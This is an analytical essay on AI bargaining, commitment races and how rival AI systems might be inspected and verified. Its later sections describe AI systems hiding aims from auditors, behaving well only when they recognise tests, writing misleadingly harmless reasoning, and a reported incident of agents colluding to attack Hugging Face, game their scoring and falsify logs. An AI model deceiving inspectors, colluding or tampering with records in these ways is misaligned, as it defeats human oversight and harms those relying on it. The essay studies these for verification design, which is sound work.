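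In the example, a flexible opponent would concede at most 0.6. If each side's attempt to commit succeeds half the time, war follows in 25% of cases and each side averages 0.475. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, war follows in 81% of cases and each side averages 0.419. Both sides still make the attempt, as long as the attempt itself uses up less than 0.009, because a side that succeeds gains whenever the other side's attempt fails. Technology that made commitments more reliable could therefore make war much more common.

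A more destructive war can also be more likely, because a flexible opponent will concede more to avoid it, which gives each side more reason to try to bind itself. Baliga and Sjöström show this in a version of their model where each side privately knows how much an attempt would lower its own payoff. Suppose this loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1, and attempts succeed half the time. If war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, each makes an attempt 40% of the time, and the chance of war is 4%. If war lowers it by 0.2, these figures rise to two thirds and 11%.

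The two sides would do better to agree beforehand that neither will try to commit. Baliga and Sjöström follow Schelling in assuming that they can't make such an agreement, because attempts to commit are part of the bargaining. In the 1750s, for example, the French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts in the disputed Ohio valley. According to one historian, they wanted to claim the land, not to start a war, but their forces clashed and neither side felt able to back down. The case fits the model only loosely, because local commanders started the clash with actions that neither government had foreseen.

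### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap by competing to commit first. He considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a believable threat if resisting would be worse. Whoever commits first can therefore control the other's actions.

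In Kokotajlo's sense, A commits first if B learns of A's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment is made earlier in time. A therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about B, because what it learns might lead it to give way. Both sides would gain if both learned more before committing, but each does better individually by committing early, when it is more likely to make a mistake.

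Such a mistake could come from a wish to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions can recommend very different divisions. The Nash solution picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains over war. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose A has no use for more than half of the disputed computing power, B values every part of it equally, and war would leave both with nothing. The Nash solution gives each side half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A a third and B two thirds, so that each gets two thirds of its maximum gain. If A has bound itself to fight unless it gets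 half, and B has bound itself to fight unless it gets two thirds, no division satisfies both.

Inspection can prevent the war that crossed letters would cause. If B sees that A has bound itself to demand 0.58, B stays flexible, takes 0.42, and there is no war. But A gets the larger share because it committed before looking, so each side would rather commit without looking. The prospect of inspection can therefore speed up the race to commit.

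A side could protect itself from the other's tricks by refusing to learn about the other until after making its own commitment. If both sides do this, neither can bully the other, but they can still make incompatible commitments and end up at war. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on this defence, but withdrew the argument within days after finding a potentially fatal flaw. It now claims only that its proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

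Two programs that read each other face a similar difficulty, because their owners must choose them before either program can read the other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates this with two AI assistants that have to agree on a meeting time. In the dispute between A and B, suppose A expects B to submit an accommodating program, which demands 0.58 unless the other program always demands 0.58, in which case it gives in. A's best reply is an unyielding program, which always demands 0.58. If B reasons the same way, both submit the unyielding program and fight. If these are the only two programs available, each side prefers the unyielding one as long as it sees more than a 10% chance that the other will be accommodating.

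When commitments are readable, an actor can also threaten an opponent for making one. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give the example of the sealed letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate should deter an attack. But suppose an enemy could read the letters and had already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letters contained that order. Ordering retaliation would then bring on an attack, while forbidding it would leave the country defenceless.

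In Landis and Schwartzbach's model, the players commit in a known order, and going first is generally an advantage. Each later player can see the earlier commitments before making its own, so commitments do not conflict by accident. Computers that run contracts on a shared public ledger can enforce such an order. Two rival powers, however, would have to agree on who goes first, even though they are competing for that position.

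One reply to Kokotajlo is that a sensible agent would not reward the winner of such a race. If B thinks an even split is fair and A demands 0.58, B can accept 55% of the time and otherwise fight. A then averages 0.499, slightly less than the 0.5 from an even split, so it gains nothing from the demand. B averages 0.411 instead of the 0.42 it would get by always accepting, which is a small loss if this policy deters most such demands.

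The policy works only if A foresees it. If A has already bound itself, believing that B would give way, the two sides fight 45% of the time. The two sides may also sincerely disagree about what is fair. If A thinks it deserves 0.55 and binds itself to get it, B has to refuse at least a third of the time to make the demand unprofitable. Critics add that an opponent could adopt the same kind of policy based on its own standard of fairness and expect B to adjust. Kokotajlo responds to such proposals by arguing that the race pushes systems to commit before they are wise enough to choose the best policy.

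Another suggestion is a waiting period, during which each side can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. This would let them correct mistakes such as the crossed letters. But if both sides had demanded 0.58, each would wait for the other to withdraw, and they would be playing Chicken again at the deadline.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* deals with commitments that a system made before it had thought of some relevant possibility. The paper proposes that when the system becomes aware of the possibility, it should reconsider its plan by asking what it would have chosen if it had known from the start. A system that had bound itself to one standard of fairness without having thought of another could then revise its demand. It would still need a way to reject arguments that its opponent designed to weaken it.

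### A fallback for clashing demands

A side can make its commitment safer by adding a fallback that applies only if the original commitment would lead to war. For example, A could bind itself to demand 0.58, but to accept an even split if B has made an incompatible demand and has the same fallback. If B is flexible, A gets 0.58 with or without the fallback.

DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that do this, which they call renegotiation programs. Each has a default program and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. In the dispute, the two programs would proceed as follows:

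1. A's program reads B's and checks that it is also a renegotiation program. B's program does the same.
2. Each works out what the two defaults would do. Both defaults demand 0.58, so the result would be war, worth 0.4 to each side.
3. Each looks up what both fallback rules prescribe in place of this war. Both prescribe an even split.
4. Because the rules agree, both programs carry out the even split, and each side gets 0.5.

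If A's rule assigned 0.55 to A and B's rule assigned 0.55 to B, the rules would conflict. Both programs would then revert to their defaults and fight.

This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties play that never leaves any of them worse off than their original strategies would have, and sometimes leaves at least one better off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea for people who send representatives to bargain for them but cannot assign probabilities to what the representatives will do. If the representatives would otherwise go to war over a territory, the people sending them could instruct them to hold a lottery instead, with the same odds as the war. In the example, this would raise each side's payoff from 0.4 to 0.5, and neither side would have to predict how often war would have occurred. Powell discusses the same lottery, and it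 still requires that the loser be unable to fight afterwards.

A side may hesitate to include a fallback because it could weaken its bargaining position. B might take A's willingness to renegotiate as a sign of weakness and treat A more harshly. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side will choose some renegotiation program if it is certain that this won't happen, assuming it also chooses to renegotiate when it expects the same payoff either way. For example, A must be certain that whenever the two programs do not end up renegotiating, B's program will respond to A's program just as it would have responded to A's default alone.

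The result also assumes that each program can read the other exactly and recognise whether it is a renegotiation program, that every program finishes running, and that both sides agree to take part. The paper leaves relaxing these conditions to later work. For rivals with armies, each side must also know that the program it has read controls the other's weapons.

Their proof does not show that the two sides will choose the same fallback. To address this, they use the least that each side could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side could do better without making the other worse off. In their scheduling example, each person gets 3 from their own favourite time slot, 1 from the other person's favourite, 1 from a third slot, and nothing if they fail to meet. Only the two favourites are efficient, and each person gets at least 1 from either, so neither risks a worse deal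 by accepting the third slot as a fallback. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, both will be willing to renegotiate at least that far, so each gets at least 1.

This guarantee is weaker when the stakes are easy to divide. An efficient division of territory could leave one side with almost nothing. Even among the settlements that both sides prefer to war, the least either could get is barely above 0.4, the value of war to each side. The even split in the worked example is much better than that, but the two sides get it only if both happen to choose it or can agree on it beforehand.

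A fallback can also lead the two sides to make more aggressive demands. If it always works, a side that binds itself gets 0.58 instead of 0.5 against a flexible opponent, and 0.5 instead of 0.42 against one that has also bound itself. Both sides would therefore always demand 0.58 and end up with the even split. If the fallback failed in 10% of clashes, they would still make these demands, but war would occur in only 10% of cases, compared with 64% without a fallback. If it failed in 70% of clashes, they would make the same demands and war would occur in 70% of cases.

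### Threats against a predictable opponent

A side that can simulate its opponent may become easier to threaten. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. But this helps both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is that the first cannot trust the second. In the paper's example, Alice wants an AI assistant to manage her savings, but its maker could instruct it to steal them. If she can simulate the assistant for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the maker cheats only 7% of the time, and both she and the maker gain on average.

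Kovařík and colleagues also describe a game in which the player who can simulate the other would prefer not to have that ability. The game can be read as a crisis in which A, the simulator, either concedes or makes a demand, and B either complies or resists. A's payoff is again listed first.

| | B complies | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A concedes** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A demands** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

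Without simulation, complying is B's better option whatever A does. A knows this, so it makes the demand and gets 2, while B gets 1. But if B knows that A always simulates it before acting, B can gain by adopting a program that resists, because A will see this and concede. A then gets 1 and B gets 2.

If A must give up some of its payoff to simulate B, A may be able to avoid this problem by not simulating. The original outcome remains an equilibrium, because A has no reason to simulate B when it already expects B to comply. But there are other equilibria. If simulating reduces A's payoff by 0.1, for example, there is one in which A simulates half the time and otherwise makes its demand without simulating, while B resists 10% of the time. They clash in the 5% of cases where B resists and A hasn't simulated it. A then averages 1.8 and B still averages 1, so the ability to simulate has introduced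 a risk of conflict without helping either side. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulator always makes its best reply to what the simulation shows. A simulator that could bind itself to ignore B's resistance would not have this problem, but it would then have joined the race to commit.

Small gains in credibility can encourage threats too. Suppose A and B have an even split and war would cost each side 0.1. A can threaten war unless B gives it more, and there is a probability k that A will carry out the threat if B refuses. B would concede up to 0.1k to avoid this risk. Suppose also that 30% of opponents never give in to threats, and that making any threat costs A 0.02 in lost trade. A's average gain from a threat is

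0.7 × 0.1k − 0.3 × 0.1k − 0.02 = 0.04k − 0.02

This is positive only if k is above 50%. If better means of commitment raised k from 45% to 55%, A would start making threats, and the risk of war would rise from zero to 16.5%. Even full credibility would not remove the risk, because A would still threaten opponents who never give in.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why threats might work better for AI systems than for people. A system could commit itself by changing its code, and others could check that it had done so. Some systems may be harder to retaliate against than any human. They may also care less about their reputation if they expect to meet few others as powerful as themselves. He finds these reasons concerning but says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

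The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a similar case in 1984. Two people who cannot deceive each other share an island, and one makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats. He can then force the other to work for him by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The other can escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes threatening him useless. But if the man with the bomb briefly forgets this and makes his usual threat, they both die.

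A surrogate goal is meant to make such failures less harmful. B gives itself, or the system that bargains for it, a new goal that it cares about as much as avoiding war, such as keeping a worthless statue intact. A can then threaten the statue instead of war. If something goes wrong and A carries out the threat, B loses only the statue. Changing a representative's payoffs in this way can produce a safe Pareto improvement, and Oesterheld and Conitzer focus on such changes.

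A must have a reason to threaten the statue instead of B's cities, so B has to respond to both threats in the same way. A must also believe that B really cares about the statue. And if A would lose much less by smashing it than by going to war, B may face more threats than before. In the last example, A's possible loss from war helped to deter A from making the threat when k was 45%. If A lost nothing by carrying out the threat, its average gain from making it would be 0.07k − 0.02, or 0.0115, so A would now benefit from threatening B. B would be safer from war but would have to make concessions more often. B could avoid this only if A would lose about as much by carrying out the surrogate threat as by carrying out the original.

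### Learning what the other side wants

Inspection can also cause a war by revealing that an opponent is not worth appeasing. Powell points out that this cannot happen in the standard models of private information. In those models, a side that knows exactly what its opponent would accept always prefers to offer it, however much that is, because it then keeps everything the war would have destroyed.

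Britain's decision to fight Hitler after learning his aims does not fit these models. When Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, accepted that this might be the first step in an eastward expansion but warned against rushing to conclusions. After Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. Powell concludes that uncertainty delayed the war, but that Britain and Germany would have fought even without it.

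Suppose B thinks there is a 70% chance that A has limited aims. A limited A would be content with 0.6 and leave B with 0.4. An unlimited A would use the concession to grow stronger, then take more until B had only 0.2. War now would be worth 0.3 to B. Without inspection, B expects 0.34 from conceding, so it concedes. With inspection, B learns A's aims, so it concedes to a limited A and fights an unlimited one. Inspection therefore raises the risk of war from zero to 30% and B's expected payoff from 0.34 to 0.37.

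B is therefore right to inspect, even though the inspection leads to war. If war now would be worth 0.5 to an unlimited A, both sides would prefer a permanent division of 0.6 and 0.4 to war, but A could not be trusted to stop there. The inspection exposes this commitment problem by removing the uncertainty that had hidden it.

Powell accepts that Germany's uncertainty about Britain, which had backed down over Czechoslovakia, could also explain the events of summer and autumn 1939. If that uncertainty was the cause, better signals of British resolve would have been the remedy, but on Powell's own reading they would not have been enough.

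In Powell's case, the side that learns more is better off. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, show that better information can hurt the side it is meant to help. They imagine an AI system whose goal is to help a defender and which can prove publicly whether the defender is strong or weak. An attacker, who initially thinks the defender is equally likely to be either, then chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The defender's payoff is listed first.

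| | Defender is strong | Defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker stays away** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Attacker makes a minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Attacker makes a major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |

Without the AI system, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from no attack, so it makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2. With the AI system, a strong defender's strength is proven publicly, because proof prevents any attack. The attacker then infers that a defender whose system gives no proof is weak, and makes a major attack on it. The defender gets 3 if strong and −10 if weak. Each happens half the time, so the average is −3.5.

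The attacker infers the same thing from silence as in the unraveling argument, but here the inference leads to a much worse attack. Each step is the best available at the time. Once the system knows that the defender is strong, silence would only invite an attack, so it cannot credibly promise to stay silent.

Keeping the system's messages private does not always help the defender. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, a defender can guess which of two situations it is in, or decline to guess. A wrong guess is disastrous, so an uninformed defender declines. The attacker responds with the milder of its two moves, and the defender gets a payoff of 3. If the attacker knows that an AI system will privately tell the defender which situation it is in, it expects a correct guess and switches to its harsher move. The defender's payoff then falls to 2, even though the system always tells it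 the truth and the attacker never sees the message.

Schelling had already noted that information can have negative value in this sense. A person who decides alone can ignore unhelpful information, but a defender cannot stop an attacker from reacting to what it believes the defender knows. In both games, the defender would do as well as before if the AI system could bind itself in advance to reveal nothing. This would work only if the attacker were sure that the system would reveal nothing even when doing so would hurt the defender.

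## Whether an inspection of an AI system can be believed

Reading an AI system's decision procedure is useful only if that procedure controls what the system's owner does. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that two advanced systems could copy themselves and let each other examine the copies until each understood what the other had committed to. In a forum discussion of this idea, a reader asked how either system would know that the copy it received was genuine. One of the people behind the proposal agreed that the question was important and knew of no paper on readable programs that answered it. They had assumed that advanced systems might find solutions that people can't foresee, but conceded that such systems might just as well find new ways to deceive each other.

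Suppose A gives B a true copy of the AI system that commands A's forces. B still needs to know whether A is running this system, whether the copy lets B predict what the system will do in a crisis, whether A will keep it in place, and whether A is hiding other systems. A can cheat on any of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cheater will choose whichever violation inspectors are least likely to detect. If B's four checks would catch cheating 99%, 95%, 90% and 60% of the time, A will cheat on the last one, and the inspection will catch A only 60% of the time.

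### How reliable an inspection has to be

Peace does not require certainty. Suppose that in the first-strike game A shows B a peaceful program but plans to strike, and the deception passes inspection with probability f. If it passes, B waits and A gets 0.55. If it fails, both strike and A gets 0.4. Peace would give A 0.5, so A does better to be honest if

0.55f + 0.4(1 − f) < 0.5

This means that f must be below 2/3, so an inspection that catches slightly more than a third of cheats is good enough.

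The requirement is stricter if a surprise attack is more decisive. If a first strike wins 95% of the time instead of 65%, a successful cheat gets 0.85, and f must be below about 0.22. In general, if the odds are even when both sides strike, f must be below

c / (pf − 0.5)

Here c is the damage a war does to each side, and pf is the chance of winning by striking first. A smaller c makes cheating more attractive, because a cheat loses less when the other side catches it. If c were 0.02 instead of 0.1 and a first strike won 95% of the time, f would have to be below 0.05.

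These thresholds assume that B strikes if it catches A cheating. If B only protested and asked for another inspection, A would lose nothing if caught, so it would have a reason to cheat however small f was.

An inspection can also reject an honest program. Suppose B's inspection does this 10% of the time and both sides then strike. Honesty is now worth only 0.49 to A, so f, the chance that a cheating program passes, must be below 0.6 instead of 2/3 to deter A from cheating. War also breaks out 10% of the time even when nobody has cheated. A stricter test would let fewer cheats through but cause more of these wars.

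One participant in the online discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?* compares inspection to airport security. Checkpoint designers don't have to be cleverer than every smuggler, as long as smuggling is hard enough compared with what it earns. Another participant objects that airport staff know roughly what they are looking for, and that an AI system that misjudges a rival may not survive. The formula accounts for the second objection, since f must be lower when a first strike is more decisive. It doesn't resolve the first, because B may have no way to estimate f for a trick that nobody has thought of.

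One lesson *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws from nuclear arms control is to avoid planning for the worst case. Small differences in how reliable inspections are can still matter. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963 differed only in the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three. Suppose there were 20 suspicious tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors picked which to visit at random. Three visits would miss the test 85% of the time, and seven would miss it 65% of the time. With the payoffs of the first-strike game, seven visits would be just enough to deter cheating and three would not. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal.

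### Whether the copy is genuine

Source code can be a poor guide to what a machine does. *Perhaps it is more important to trust the people* retells a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a doctored compiler he had built. A compiler translates readable code into instructions for a machine. When Thompson's compiler translated the login program, it added a secret way in. When it translated a clean copy of the compiler's source code, it added the code for doctoring both the login program and future compilers. Reading the source code of both programs line by line would reveal nothing wrong. If A controls the software that loads and runs its system, B faces the same problem even if everything A hands over is accurate.

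B could test the copy by running it in a sealed environment, using it to predict how A's real system will respond to events, and comparing the predictions with what happens. If the two behaved differently in one case in 1,000, about 3,000 comparisons would give B a 95% chance of noticing a difference. But A needs them to differ only once, when it attacks, and B can't observe that case in advance.

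B could also examine the machine itself. One participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* suggests attaching instruments to A's processor, copying its memory and working out what it is running, but admits that this isn't realistic for the hardware that large models use. Alternatively, A could rebuild its system from scratch while B watched. For a large neural network, this would mean repeating months of training in front of a rival, who would learn how to build one.

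Hardware attestation is a more practical method, and Intel, AMD and ARM have all developed versions of it. A chip computes a hash of the software it is running, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes, and signs it with a key that nobody can extract from the device. Someone elsewhere can then check what is running and where, without trusting the other software on the machine (*Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026).

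If B trusts the chip, a match between the signed fingerprint and B's copy is good evidence that the copy is genuine. To trust the chip, B must believe that the manufacturer built no back door into it and gave nobody else the key. Two rival states may not agree on a manufacturer they both trust. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach. One research problem they describe is how to scan a finished chip to check that it matches its published design.

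Even a perfect attestation would only identify the software. *Who Governs the Machine?* notes that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it. The attestation must also cover the network's instructions and stored notes, because the same network might keep the peace under one set of instructions and attack under another.

### Predicting what a network will do

If B has a genuine copy of A's network, it still has to work out what the network would do in a crisis. Researchers have had some success with a related task, finding an aim deliberately trained into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without being told about its hidden aim. Three teams could examine the model's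 weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

Three successes in three attempts are encouraging but don't establish that f is low. They are statistically compatible with a method that misses as many as 63% of hidden aims. A miss rate that high would be barely acceptable in the original first-strike game and far too high if a first strike were decisive. A rival would also try harder than these researchers did to hide its aim, and might refuse to hand over its training data.

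B could instead put the copy through simulated crises, but the copy might recognise them as tests and behave well only in them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, against a human baseline of 0.92. A score of 0.83 means that, given one example of each kind, the model would pick out the test 83% of the time.

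An AI system can deceive inspectors even if it often can't tell a test from reality. Suppose A's system attacks only when it is confident that an opportunity is real. It mistakes 1% of tests for real opportunities and attacks, and it recognises half of the real ones. In the original first-strike game, B would have to run at least 23 independent tests to make this deception unprofitable. If a first strike won 95% of the time, B would need 101. B would need more tests if they resembled each other, and no number would be enough if A's system waited for a cue that none of them contained.

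Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an inspector could also read this text for signs that a model is planning an attack. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. An inspector who relied on the text would have missed most cases. Planning an attack probably takes more written reasoning than using a hint, so it might be easier to spot. But an owner who expected inspectors could train a model to write reasoning that looked harmless.

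All three studies used models that are now more than a year old. Newer models may be better both at hiding their aims and at inspecting other models.

Clifton suggests that a complex system's willingness to fight could depend on factors that are hard to summarise, so that the only way to learn it would be to run computationally demanding simulations of what the system would do in different situations. If A's system would think for a day before deciding whether to go to war, B, with equal computing power, might need 100 days to find out what A's system would do in 100 different crises, and by then that system might have changed. At most one of two rivals could inspect the other if, as one participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* concludes, an inspector would need much more computing power than the system it was inspecting.

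Another participant replies that a system which wants others to trust it can make itself easier to inspect, for example by reducing itself to something that runs on a single processor. It is unclear what this reduced version would reveal about the full one. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes using powerful networks to write ordinary programs, proving that the programs behave as intended, and deploying those instead of the networks. A and B could each put a short, proven program in charge of their weapons and keep the network as an adviser. The rule for using the weapons would then be easy to read, but the program would still act on the network's output. If A's network reported that B had attacked, A's program would strike, so B would still have to predict A's network.

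### Verifying agreements about AI

Most work on whether an AI system will stay in place, and whether its owner has others, concerns treaties between states. In a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state had trained and used its declared models as it claimed, that these models had the required properties, that known data centres were doing nothing undeclared, and that there were no hidden data centres.

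One paper describes six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle detect violations alone, so a violation would have to get past all of them. If two layers each missed 40% of violations and their errors were unrelated, only 16% would get past both, which is below the 22% that a decisive first strike requires. But if the same trick defeated both layers, the second would add nothing.

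These methods are better at showing how a state uses its computing power than at showing how its systems make decisions.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip attestation** | Which software a chip is running | What that software will do |
| **Devices between chips** | Whether the data exchanged fits the declared work | Whether the declared system is peaceful |
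| **Power and other sensors** | Roughly how much computing took place | Which program did it |
| **On-site inspectors** | Where the chips are and how many there are | What the chips do after the visit |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | What staff know about the system | What staff don't know or agree to hide |

The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the chip and sensor methods until much more research is done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but notes that inspectors cannot monitor a site continuously. It also describes Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits. They judged the highest level, which combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, "not yet technically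 and organizationally feasible".

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing verification methods on exported chips before using them in a wider agreement. For example, an auditor could direct a live video tour of a data centre to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer said they would be. Such tests would give both sides practice but would not show what an AI system would do in a crisis.

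A monitor at the edge of a data centre could keep a continuous record between inspectors' visits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. In the version described in *If you can't trust then verify*, a device copies each output to the inspecting side's computer, which computes the fingerprint. Inspectors could later choose some fingerprints, ask the owner for the data behind them, and check whether the declared model produces the same output.

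Such spot checks are much better at catching common violations than rare ones. If 1% of outputs came from an undeclared model, checking 150 at random would miss it 22% of the time, a miss rate just low enough to deter a decisive first strike. But an order to attack might be one output in a million. A check of 150 would almost certainly miss it, and would probably come too late even if it found it.

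Small hidden systems are a larger gap. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, because verifying smaller ones could mean intruding on ordinary computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. These limits make sense for a treaty on training new models, but running an existing model takes far fewer chips. If sensors could measure the work of 100,000 chips to within 1%, A could use 1,000 of them to run a second copy with different instructions, then put that copy in command of its forces. Baker and colleagues think chip features and devices between chips might reveal such small uses, but they doubt that sensors or staff would, because the work could fall within the sensors' margin of error and would involve only a few people.

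A's logs might prove that A was running the agreed program, but not that it was running nothing else. A participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* proposes using up A's spare computing power so that it cannot run a second system. If A had 100 units of computing power and the program needed 70, B could require A to use the other 30 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Critics reply that A might find a faster way to run the program. If A could run it with 50 units, it would have 20 to spare. The puzzles would also leave an honest A without spare capacity in an emergency, and the scheme works only if B knows how much computing power A has.

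A system might also tamper with the logs. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Inspectors therefore need records that the inspected system cannot alter.

### What governments have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to meet by November for a dialogue on advanced AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Both countries could do all of this without inspecting each other's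 systems. The incident channel would depend on what each side chose to report. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to disclose to each other.

Bessent said after the November talks that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The promise would be very hard to verify. Inspectors might confirm that a program waits for a person's approval before it fires, but they could not confirm that the person does more than approve whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could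 come to rely on such recommendations.

Ten AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined several governments in November in a declaration that commits the companies to allow some independent testing of their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments had not signed it and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. Experts interviewed for Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* doubted that a voluntary agreement would work. Independent testers could still develop methods that states might later use on each other.

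*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the US and China could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that each could check. It discusses methods based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and concludes that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and work with officials and companies.

### Systems that can fight before they can inspect

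Clifton suggests that early AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine each other's inner workings, redesign themselves or build a successor that both sides trust. If so, they may be little better than people at solving problems of private information and commitment.

Even systems that could make themselves readable might put it off, because the redesign would take time that a rival could use to get ahead. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning a war, and a settlement gives each a share equal to its chance of winning. If both stay unreadable, there is a 20% chance of a war that reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so each averages 0.48. If both make themselves readable, there is no war and each gets 0.5. But if only A does so, its chance of winning drops to 30%, and it gets 0.3 while B gets 0.7.

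A therefore does better to stay unreadable whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, and the two sides cannot use readable programs to escape it because neither has one yet. They might do better by redesigning themselves in small steps. If each unmatched step lowered a side's chance of winning by only 2 percentage points, a side could take one step, see whether its rival did the same, and stop if it didn't. Each side would need to see how much time and computing power the other was putting into the redesign, which is much easier to measure than what a finished system will do.

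## Whether AI systems are the unitary, rational parties the model assumes

The bargaining model treats each side as a single rational party that would rather not fight. States fit this loosely, because a government works through ministers and generals who want different things. AI systems might fit it better, since a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. But copies don't always share aims, and some ways of training a system could make it like fighting.

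### Copies on opposite sides

Copies of one model have the same weights, so two copies that see the same evidence are less likely to disagree about p than a person and an AI system would be. Their aims can still conflict, for example if A's owner tells one copy to win the disputed computing power for A and B's owner tells another to win it for B.

*AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports simulated nuclear crises in which each model played one game against a copy of itself. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached the nuclear part of the escalation scale by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The Claude game shows that identical copies can still fight each other, though one game per model is too few to show how often they do.

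### The attack on Hugging Face

Copies without opposing roles behaved very differently in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had its own task and was meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

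Each agent would pass or fail on its own, so each had a reason to use the others' discoveries and contribute nothing. METR noticed no free-riding. Agents shared findings that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that would probably make them fail so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. One agent assigned about a tenth of all the work while it was active. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in.

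The group still had trouble acting as one. Agents invented rules for shared files that let one agent veto a plan or tell the others to hold off. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite its order to hold. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. One agent refused to take part in the attack because it judged the activity malicious.

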